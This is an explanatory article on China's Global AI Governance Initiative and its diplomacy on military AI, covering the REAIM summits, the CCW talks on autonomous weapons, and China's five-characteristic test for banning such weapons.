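# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its positions on military AI and autonomous weapons

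## What the Initiative says about military AI

The Global AI Governance Initiative is China's statement of principles on how the world should develop and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Most of the text covers civilian matters such as data protection, testing, bias and help for developing countries, but it includes one sentence on armed forces, whose wording Chinese diplomats have since returned to in discussions of military AI.

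The Initiative has no legal force and no procedure for other states to sign it. The official English text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), introduces its points with "we would like to suggest the following" and usually phrases them with "should".

Five days after the announcement, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it as a document of the General Assembly, where it became A/78/565 (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Member states routinely make such requests, and circulation involves no vote, so the document number does not show that the Assembly endorsed the text. Zhang chose agenda items on information technology, science and development, cybercrime and the treaty against biological weapons, none of which concerns conventional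 weapons.

### The sentence on military use

The Initiative calls for "all countries, especially major countries" to adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" toward the "research, development, and application of AI technologies in the military field". This is its only sentence on military use, and it comes at the end of a paragraph on "AI for good", straight after a call to stop terrorists and criminal gangs from misusing the technology.

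The appeal applies to every state, but especially to large ones. China does not define "major countries", but it plainly counts itself among them. The Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which outlines its wider security policy, states that major countries "shoulder particularly important responsibilities" for international peace. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), China's current UN ambassador, Fu Cong, described the country to the Security Council as a responsible major country. The appeal therefore covers China as well as the United States, and other governments can fairly hold China to it. They could accuse China of inconsistency, but not of breaking a legal duty.

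The Initiative gives no test for telling a prudent and responsible government from any other. China came closest to providing one eighteen months later in a submission to the UN, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). The submission explains a "prudent and responsible approach" as one in which states may keep strengthening their "legitimate defense capabilities" but should not seek absolute military advantage through AI or undermine the legitimate security interests of others. They should also avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race. These points all concern rivalry between states, and the submission covers human control of weapons under a separate heading. The explanation also leaves each government to judge which of its own capabilities are legitimate.

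*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, uses the same phrase when it claims a "prudent and responsible approach to arms trade". For arms sales, China has three principles for military exports, a pledge to sell only to sovereign states, and a requirement that buyers supply end-user certificates. The Initiative has no comparable rules for military AI.

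The Initiative's wording on military AI covers activities from laboratory research, before any weapon exists, through to use. The Chinese original, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, has 研发和使用 ("research and development, and use"), so "application" in the English version should include use on the battlefield. The Initiative does not list exports or transfers to other states among these activities.

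The Initiative lacks several things that arms control agreements normally contain. It does not define military AI, so the same wording covers software that orders spare parts and software that chooses targets. It does not prohibit any weapon or any use of one, and it includes no duty to report and no means of verification. It does not name international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in armed conflict; the paragraph on military AI refers only generally to "relevant international laws". Human control appears in a passage about trustworthy AI that is directed at "R&D entities" and does not mention weapons.

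The government also did not present military restraint as a main theme. On the day of the launch, China's Foreign Ministry listed the Initiative's "core components" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and the sentence on military AI was not among them.

### The 2021 position paper

China had used this wording almost two years before the Initiative, in a position paper it submitted in December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, called the paper the country's first proposal to regulate military AI, Xinhua (2021) reported. Li also told the conference that "great powers" in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post.

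The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) has eight headings. The Initiative's sentence derives directly from the first, on strategic security, which states that countries, "especially major countries", need to develop and apply military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The same section also includes an appeal to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", which the Initiative omits without a replacement.

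| Heading in the 2021 paper | What China proposed in 2021 | Nearest passage in the Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | Prudence and responsibility; no pursuit of absolute military advantage; no damage to strategic balance | Prudence and responsibility only |
| Military policies | AI never a tool for starting wars or pursuing hegemony; no use of an AI advantage against other states' territory | Opposition to using AI against other states' sovereignty, in a passage on disinformation and interference |
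| Law and ethics | Weapons that comply with international humanitarian law; fewer collateral casualties | Respect for "relevant international laws" |
| Technological security | Weapons under human control, with human suspension possible at any time | Human control of AI in general |
| Research and development | Self-restraint; humans finally responsible; training for operators | Explainable and predictable AI; accountability in general |
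| Risk management and control | Tiered regulation of military uses; no premature use; limits on proliferation | Tiered management of AI in general |
| Rules-making | A universal international regime for military AI | Frameworks based on broad consensus; UN discussions on an institution to govern AI |
| International cooperation | Help for developing countries; rights to technological progress and "peaceful uses" | Help for developing countries; equal rights to "develop and use AI" |

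The Initiative omits or generalizes almost every military provision in China's 2021 paper. There is little evidence that China has retreated from those positions. The 2021 paper dealt only with military AI, whereas the Initiative covers all of AI policy in a few pages. China has also never withdrawn the 2021 paper, and its April 2025 submission cited both documents and restored the clause on absolute military advantage.

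China had also begun trimming its language before Xi's speech. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for the CCW's expert talks, kept the phrase "prudent and responsible manner" and linked it to a defensive military policy and humanitarian law, but left out the reference to absolute advantage. The language was sharper again in July 2023, when Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, urged states to oppose using AI "to seek military hegemony" and to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". The Initiative, released three months later, included neither phrase.

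The 2021 paper was not very strict. In it, China wrote of restraint "while developing advanced weapon systems" and proposed no ban, so the objection in the title of The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) is correct. But China did demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, which an engineer could try to meet, or fail to meet. The Initiative contains nothing that specific on weapons.

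### Equal rights and "exclusive groups"

The next paragraph of the Initiative calls for every country, regardless of its size or system of government, to have "equal rights to develop and use AI". China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", technological monopolies, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

This passage is much more specific than the one on armed forces because it names the conduct China objects to. Zhang had been more pointed in July 2023, when he told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" to hold back other countries' technology.

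The two paragraphs can conflict. The same chips and models serve civilian and military purposes, so a government that wants to slow a rival's military AI will often restrict exports. Under the Initiative, each state restrains itself, and restraining others by denying them technology looks illegitimate. The 2021 paper limited the claim slightly by referring to "peaceful uses". The equal right in the Initiative has no such limit, though the omission is weak evidence of a deliberate claim to military AI.

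### What China has repeated since 2023

Whether the Initiative's sentence on military AI appears in a later Chinese text depends largely on the audience. Security officials use it routinely. Six weeks after the launch, Defence Ministry spokesman Wu Qian answered a question about a possible agreement with the United States on military AI. His answer, in the ministry's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), repeated the sentence nearly word for word. He also opposed using an AI advantage against other states' sovereignty and territory and called for permanent human control of weapons, both points from the 2021 paper.

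The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), a document on AI and development that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in July of that year, has thirteen points on industry, data, energy, standards and safety. It never mentions military use or weapons. A Chinese plan for international AI cooperation followed in July 2026. The summary in China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) covers data, computing power, open-source software and training, and includes no military item.

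The November 2025 white paper on arms control has a whole section on military AI, so the topic's absence from the 2025 plan did not signal a change of policy. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, counts the chapter containing that section, on "emerging fields", as the biggest change from China's arms control papers of 1995 and 2005. In the section, the government repeats the call for prudence and restores both human control and international humanitarian law. It also pledges that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", whereas the Initiative never addresses China's own conduct. In the same sentence, however, the government says China is building modern forces in line with "global military revolution trends". The white paper gives no measure for telling modernisation from racing, which a reader would need to check the pledge.

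The appeal against absolute military advantage is also missing from that section. Similar words appear near the front of the white paper, in an accusation that "a certain country", recognisable as the United States from the treaties it has left, "seeks absolute strategic superiority". Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) reports that China's delegate made the charge against the United States by name in an October 2026 speech on nuclear and missile forces.

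China's 2026 statements on military AI stay close to its established line. In June the disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military use of AI was an irreversible trend. He called for prudence, responsibility and human control of weapons "at all times", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Fu Cong went further at the Security Council on 23 September. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he repeated the call for prudence, warned against miscalculation and an arms race, and opposed using such weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, which international humanitarian law already forbids. He also added a demand that goes beyond that prohibition, that humans must always keep the final power of decision. In the same speech he condemned exclusive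 "small circles" in technology, repeating the pairing from 2023.

### The three forums

For most of the past decade, government discussions of military AI focused on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun 2025) describes how the talks have widened since 2023 to include software that helps officers choose targets, plan operations and analyse intelligence. Most of these talks take place in three forums, and each gives reluctant governments a different way to refuse.

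REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits held outside the UN and attended by governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The 2023 summit in The Hague produced the Call to Action, the 2024 summit in Seoul the Blueprint for Action, and the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, the Pathways to Action. Governments can endorse each document by adding their names to a public list of supporters, which creates no legal duty. The documents are not put to a vote, so a government that declines to endorse one does not block it. China endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint or the Pathways.

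The CCW, by contrast, can produce binding law. It opened for signature in 1981, and its parties add rules on particular weapons, such as mines or blinding lasers, through protocols that bind the states that accept them. The convention has 128 parties, according to Sputnik's *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026). China has joined it and all five protocols, and in a working paper called the CCW the "most appropriate forum" for discussing lethal autonomous weapons (China, 2025). A CCW Group of Governmental Experts has met on the subject since 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so one objector can block a text or strip it of substance. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the review conference of November 2026. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its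 legal status open.

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, each with one vote and no veto, so an outvoted state cannot block a resolution. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on drafts about weapons before the full Assembly does. Resolutions on arms are recommendations, but they can lead to further work. After Resolution 79/239 of 2024, for example, governments submitted their views on military AI, including China's paper of April 2025. The Secretary-General summarised these views in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). The Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote after consensus has failed, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it, and China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. Autonomous weapons are now on the Assembly's agenda too. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026)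 record in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the discussions spread during 2025 from Geneva, where the CCW meets, to New York.

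## China at the REAIM summits of 2023, 2024 and 2026

China endorsed only the Call to Action, eight months before Xi announced the Initiative. The United States endorsed the Call to Action and the Blueprint, but not the Pathways.

| Summit | States attending | Endorsers, by the host government's count | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 80 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
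| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 | 61 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 45, including late endorsers | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

### The Hague, February 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit, and its outcome document, the Call to Action, required very little of endorsers. In its 25 points, they mostly "recognise", "note" and "stress" (REAIM, 2023). They recognise a need to assess the risks of military AI and affirm the importance of human oversight. Their firmest promise is that they "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. The text sets no prohibitions or deadlines and does not mention nuclear weapons. It warns against adopting AI without enough testing, but also warns that governments which adopt it too slowly may end up at "a military disadvantage".

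A government could endorse all this without changing anything it did. China had less reason to hesitate than most governments, because its 2021 position paper had already covered human responsibility, training and premature use.

Reports differ on how many governments joined. Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, put the number at more than 60. Courthouse News reported 60, and said another twenty states attended but had not signed. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57, including China and the United States. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) also gives 57, and adds that Russia was the only permanent Security Council member missing.

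A 2026 Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, describes the endorsers of both earlier summits as around 60 nations "excluding China". That is true of Seoul in 2024, but the Dutch list includes China among the endorsers in 2023. Reuters had also reported China's signature at the time, in an article published in the South China Morning Post as *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

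China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, led the Chinese delegation. According to Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*, he opposed using AI to pursue absolute military advantage, objected to man-made barriers in science and technology, and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. China therefore had reservations from the start about governing AI outside the UN, but it still endorsed the document.

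The United States used the same summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. China recommended working through the UN instead, the South China Morning Post reported. Governments in the American process held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

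### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea held the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Representatives of more than 90 governments attended the ministerial session and 61 states supported the Blueprint for Action, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China joined the ministerial session but did not support the text, according to a Korea Herald article, Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Some reports give the article's figure of 96 countries, which covers all 1,952 participants, including people from companies and universities.

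China was one of about 30 governments that attended the Seoul summit without endorsing its blueprint, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. India and Israel also did not endorse it, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). The hosts did not invite Russia.

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has 20 points and is broader and more detailed than the Call to Action. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave its views on most of the same subjects seven months later, in its April 2025 submission to the UN.

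| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 | China's UN submission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A need to assess the risks of different uses | Named risks, including arms races and escalation; five high-impact uses that deserve attention | Risk assessment; avoidance of miscalculation and arms races |
| Human role | Human responsibility and oversight | "Appropriate human involvement", including judgement and control over the use of force | Weapon systems under human control; humans finally responsible |
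| Testing | A warning against adoption without enough testing | Further talks on testing protocols, national oversight and monitoring | A testing system based on levels of risk |
| Law | Compliance with international legal obligations | Humanitarian law by name; legal review procedures | Humanitarian law by name; nothing on legal reviews |
| Trust between states | Exchange of good practices | Confidence-building and risk-reduction measures | Dialogue to enhance mutual understanding |
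| Proliferation | Nothing | No use of AI to spread weapons of mass destruction; controls to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors" | Lower proliferation risks, without hindering peaceful uses |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control and involvement in actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Nothing |

Endorsers of the Blueprint only "encourage the development" of two of the additions, legal reviews and confidence-building measures. A legal review is a government's own check on whether a new weapon would break international law. Confidence-building measures are steps, such as exchanging information, that make rival armed forces less likely to misread each other.

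The document made less progress on risk assessment than the hosts suggested. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that it laid out what kind of risk assessments governments should make. The published text lists risks, singling out AI-enabled weapons, software that supports combat decisions, and AI in cyber, electronic and information warfare, but it describes no procedure for assessing them. Endorsers commit only to further discussion of testing.

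Even so, the Blueprint is much more specific than the Initiative's one sentence on military use. It gives a list, which it describes as not exhaustive, of what responsible military AI involves: ethical and human-centred use, compliance with the law, accountability that never passes to a machine, safeguards against malfunction and bias, human involvement, and staff who can understand and trace a system's output. Critics of a particular targeting system could use this list to ask whether its operators understood what it recommended, a question they could not draw from the words "prudent and responsible".

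China's language is stricter than the Blueprint's on one point, though, which is human control. China wrote in its 2025 submission that weapon systems "must be under human control", whereas endorsers of the Blueprint accept only "appropriate" human involvement, without defining what is appropriate. Only the Blueprint's nuclear clause has no counterpart in China's submission, although the clauses on legal reviews and confidence-building measures have at best loose counterparts.

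Chinese officials described their part in the summit but did not explain China's absence from the list of supporters. Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of arms control at the foreign ministry, led the delegation. He repeated the Initiative's appeal to all countries, "especially the major powers", and urged governments to strengthen risk assessment and train personnel, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). The newspaper complained that foreign media, including Reuters, had "hyped" the absence, but did not deny it.

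On 11 September, a reporter from the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning to share more details about the summit (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). She cited the Initiative, listed five principles that the delegation had presented, starting with a prudent and responsible attitude, and said that other parties had recognised them well. Fox News (2024) noted that she did not say why China had withheld its support, though nobody had asked her. She also did not mention the Blueprint.

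### A Coruña, February 2026

The Spanish summit's document, the Pathways to Action, was meant to put the earlier principles into practice. Under the text (REAIM, 2026), governments are to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, and train personnel before they use a system in operations. They should also consider risk assessments before deployment. Governments would share information with each other on policies and review methods, but only "where consistent with national security". They would also explore visits to facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. These measures between states are voluntary. The Pathways contain nothing on nuclear weapons.

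Support fell sharply at the 2026 summit, where 35 of the 85 states attending signed the declaration on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Three weeks later, 40 had signed, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The list of signatories on the host's page, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45 and does not include China or the United States.

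Some of the missing governments did not object to the text. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had all endorsed the Call to Action but are not on the Spanish list. Several attendees told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The United States had changed its position more openly. A Pentagon AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Just Security, replaced "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and accepted "any lawful use" as the only limit on military AI.

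Li Chijiang, another deputy head of arms control, spoke for China. According to the Chinese readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he asked all countries to keep to a "bottom line of prudence and responsibility", give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage" and ensure that weapons always remain under human control. He also said that China would develop military AI in line with its security needs, stay out of any arms race and be transparent about its policy. The readout, as Geopolitechs reports it, gives no reason for China's decision not to endorse the Pathways. The promise of transparency makes that decision harder to understand, since sharing information on national policies is one of the Pathways' main recommendations.

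### Explanations for the Seoul decision

Analysts and journalists have offered their own explanations, as there is no official one. A good explanation has to account for what changed, because China had accepted a document from the same forum nineteen months earlier.

Many reports pointed to the nuclear clause. Fortune ran an AFP story under the title *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), although the summit text has 20 points and nuclear use takes up only part of one. Just Security states that the clause was China's main objection, but cites no source. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) offers some circumstantial support, reporting that China had refused before the summit to commit to keeping nuclear decisions in human hands. GZERO attributed this to the White House, but the American official it quoted said only that all countries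 should sign up to the principle. Experts told GZERO that Beijing supported human control of powerful weapons in general but avoided direct statements about AI and nuclear launch.

Two months after the Seoul summit, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China repeated the point in its summary of the meeting, Reuters reported in Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the affirmation the first such statement by the two countries. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its stance since Seoul. Sullivan answered "I can't speak to their decision-making" and added only that the two sides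 had not had this agreement at their leaders' previous summit, a year earlier.

The Lima statement makes it hard to argue that China rejected the Blueprint because it wanted to let machines decide on nuclear war, unless it changed its position within ten weeks. The nuclear clause could still have been a reason for the rejection, because it covers more than the Lima statement. Biden and Xi spoke about the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint asks for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. On a natural reading, this includes the analysis of warning data before a leader decides and the systems that carry out the order. A government could reserve the decision for its leader, automate much of the rest and still honour what Xi affirmed in Lima, but it would find it harder to comply with the Blueprint. RSIS (2025) treats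 the clause and the Lima statement as signs of one growing consensus, which overlooks that China accepted only the narrower wording.

The nuclear clause may well have put China off in 2024, but it cannot explain why China did not endorse the 2026 A Coruña text, which omitted it. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, arguing that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. However, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had all accepted the clause in Seoul.

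China may have declined to endorse the later documents because they were more detailed. It endorsed only the vaguest of the three, and the total number of endorsers fell when the text became most practical. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters in 2026 that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, though she was not speaking about China in particular. The explanation is weak for risk assessment, training and human control, because China recommends all three itself. It is more plausible for legal reviews and confidence-building measures, which would expose more of what the Chinese armed forces are doing. But even in these areas the Blueprint only encourages governments to develop measures, so endorsing it would have committed China to little.

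Jin Liang, a Chinese journalist at the Beijing Daily, has made nearly the opposite complaint. According to a summary by Geopolitechs, Jin wrote that China stayed out in 2026 partly because principles such as "responsible use" were too vague. Jin also argued that the declaration could entrench Western technological dominance, and that China needs room to develop its own military AI while it catches up. Jin's article is not a government statement, and it concerns the Pathways, not the Blueprint. The complaint about vagueness is also hard to take at face value, since the Initiative uses "responsible" without defining it.

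Jin's point about catching up resembles the explanation based on rivalry with Washington. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that some observers suspect China wants to put AI into its forces as fast as it can, and suggests that American limits on advanced chips make China wary of any framework that might slow it further. But the Blueprint has no legal force and says that work on responsible AI should "not hamper" research and development. The United States was in the same race and endorsed it. Rivalry would explain more if it made China suspicious of particular wording. The passage on keeping harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors" might be an example, because the Blueprint does not define such actors. Washington could cite the phrase to defend its export controls, though there is no evidence that Chinese officials read it that way.

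Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gave Fox News a simpler reason, that China is wary of any agreement it did not help to design. The Netherlands, South Korea and Britain are all American allies, and China has long preferred UN forums. The 2023 record contradicts the broad form of Herman's claim, since Dutch and South Korean diplomats had also run the summit in The Hague. By September 2024, however, China had its own Initiative to promote, and both Ma and Mao drew on it when they spoke about Seoul. The Blueprint names the American political declaration among other efforts on military AI but does not mention the Initiative. In Lima, by contrast, China helped to write the text, and the two presidents agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

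Who drafted the documents and what they contained together explain China's decisions better than either factor does alone. In 2023 China endorsed a document that other governments had drafted and that contained almost nothing of substance. It declined in 2024 and 2026, when the documents contained provisions it had not drafted. This explanation would also account for the 2026 decision at A Coruña without relying on the nuclear clause. It is still an inference from three decisions, and China could decline in 2026 with little diplomatic harm because the United States had declined too.

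## Which autonomous weapons China would prohibit

In the CCW talks China has proposed its own ban, whereas at the REAIM summits it responded to texts that other governments had drafted. The ban would cover only weapons that combine five characteristics, a definition so narrow that few weapons, if any, would meet it. China has supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons since 2016, but it now attaches conditions to negotiating one.

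### From 2016 to 2022

In a December 2016 position paper for the CCW's fifth review conference, China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. It argued that existing law left a gap and suggested the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. That protocol was a precedent for banning a weapon before it came into general use.

China gave more detail in April 2018, when the Group of Governmental Experts met in Geneva. In a working paper dated 11 April, it described lethal autonomous weapons as fully autonomous ones and listed five characteristics they should have. Two days later its delegation proposed a short protocol that would ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. Human Rights Watch, in a 2020 survey of national positions, recorded that China favoured a ban on use but not on development or production. A state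 could also stockpile the weapons under such a ban.

The blinding-laser protocol is similarly limited because it bans use and transfer but not development or production. This limit could matter more for autonomous weapons, because a software update might allow a drone that needs a human operator to work without one. Rivals would find it hard to tell from the outside which version a state had stockpiled.

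In its 2022 working paper, China applied the five characteristics only to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whereas in 2018 it had used them to describe lethal autonomous weapons as a whole. It also added a category of "acceptable" weapons, which may have a high degree of autonomy. China proposed a two-tier approach that would prohibit the unacceptable weapons and regulate the acceptable ones. It wrote that this classification did not settle the definition of lethal autonomous weapons, but it had now explicitly approved of some highly autonomous weapons that its 2018 definition had merely left out.

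China justified the split by arguing that a weapon goes through several steps before it kills: observation, orientation, decision and action. It said autonomy in some of these steps does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, so a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences. Its example was reconnaissance drones, which can be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns if the autonomy plays no part in killing.

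China's 2022 paper also left unclear whether states could still develop unacceptable weapons. It proposed a legal instrument to "prohibit" them and again cited the blinding-laser protocol, but on research and development it asked countries only for more "self-restraint".

### The five characteristics

China defined the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon as follows:

1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
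2. **Autonomy:** humans neither intervene nor exercise control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution:** it learns by interacting with its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

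The definitions of autonomy and evolution are hard to apply. China did not explain when a weapon's task begins, so it is unclear whether an officer who chooses the area and launches the weapon has already intervened. Evolution depends on what people expected, so a developer accused of building such a weapon could reply that it behaved as expected. China seems to have recognised the difficulty, because it encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria" for both.

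To be acceptable, a weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. It must be secure and reliable and comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution in international humanitarian law. These principles require an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and to take care to limit that harm. The people who develop and use the weapon must be thoroughly trained.

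However, China left enforcement to each government. It said countries should "decide on their own specific measures" according to their national situation, and suggested workshops and exchanges of practice to help them. It did not propose a common technical standard or outside inspection.

### Three hypothetical weapons

A worked example shows how much depends on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics or only one.

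The first weapon is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one attacks only radar vehicles, and its operator watches it and can recall it until the last moment. The second is an armed sentry that fires at anyone who enters a strip of land. Nobody can switch it off once it is active, but its software never changes. The third is a swarm of armed drones that cannot be stopped and that learns during its mission in ways its designers did not foresee.

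| Test | Recallable munition | Armed sentry | Learning swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | Yes | Depends on what it attacks |
| Evolution | No | No | Yes |
| **Prohibited if all five are required?** | No | No | Only if it is indiscriminate |
| **Prohibited if any one is enough?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
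| **Prohibited if lethality and one other are enough?** | No | Yes | Yes |

If a weapon must have all five traits to be banned, the sentry falls outside the ban because it does not learn, although it kills everyone who comes near and nobody can stop it. An ordinary landmine has much the same traits. The ban covers the swarm if it attacks whatever it finds, but not if it attacks only tanks, even though its designers can neither predict what it will do nor stop it.

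The "any one" reading cannot be right if taken literally. Every armed drone is lethal, so this reading would ban even the recallable munition and leave China's category of acceptable weapons almost empty. A more sensible version prohibits lethal weapons that also have any one of the other four characteristics. It would ban the sentry and the swarm but not the recallable munition.

China proposed a legal ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics", which supports the reading that a weapon must have all five to be banned. Strictly, the phrase means that having all five is enough for a ban, but it doesn't rule out banning a weapon that has only four. China also wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons should "include but not limited to" the five. That could mean that other traits might also make a weapon unacceptable, or that a weapon must have more than these five to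 be unacceptable.

In July 2022, China's delegation removed most of the doubt about how to read the five features. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) reports that Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, which could leave room for non-lethal autonomous weapons. China replied that the features must be taken together, not singled out.

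The sentry also falls into a gap between China's two categories. The proposed ban would not cover it because it does not have all five characteristics. It is not acceptable either, because people cannot suspend it and it does not distinguish between civilians and combatants. China did not explain what should happen to weapons in this gap.

### The criticism that the ban is empty

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, makes the main criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He argues that requiring all five traits draws a "remarkably narrow line" and leaves a wide range of autonomous weapons outside the ban, including many that China is developing. Such weapons could still fail to tell civilians from combatants or behave unpredictably in a crowded setting. He adds that when a loosely supervised machine carries out most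 tasks, it is harder to establish which commander is responsible for an unlawful attack.

A further criticism is that China's ban would rule out almost nothing of military value and add little to existing law on the use of weapons. Few commanders would want a weapon that they cannot stop, that attacks regardless of the target and that develops unexpected abilities, since it could attack their own troops. Using it would also already be illegal, because international humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks.

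The best reply is that the proposal also sets conditions for acceptable weapons. If states applied these strictly, they could not field the sentry or the swarm, because neither can be suspended. Chinese officials have also called for human control without limiting it to weapons with the five traits. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2024 that the relevant weapon systems "should remain under human control". Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) reports that a defence ministry spokesman applied the requirement to "all relevant weapon systems" in March 2026. A narrow ban might also be the only kind that states with advanced weapons programmes would accept, and they could widen it later.

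This reply rebuts the charge that China would accept any weapon outside the ban, but not the charge that its proposal would constrain nobody. Each government would itself apply the conditions that would exclude the sentry and the swarm, and outsiders would find this hard to check. Mako notes that China has a treaty duty to review new weapons for legality but, like other major powers, reveals very little about its reviews. The proposal would be much stronger if China moved two of its conditions, human control and the ability to suspend a weapon, from national regulation into the binding ban.

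### Other two-tier proposals

By 2022 the vast majority of states in the talks supported prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others, according to Acheson. China's proposal took the same approach, and the main disagreement was over which weapons to prohibit.

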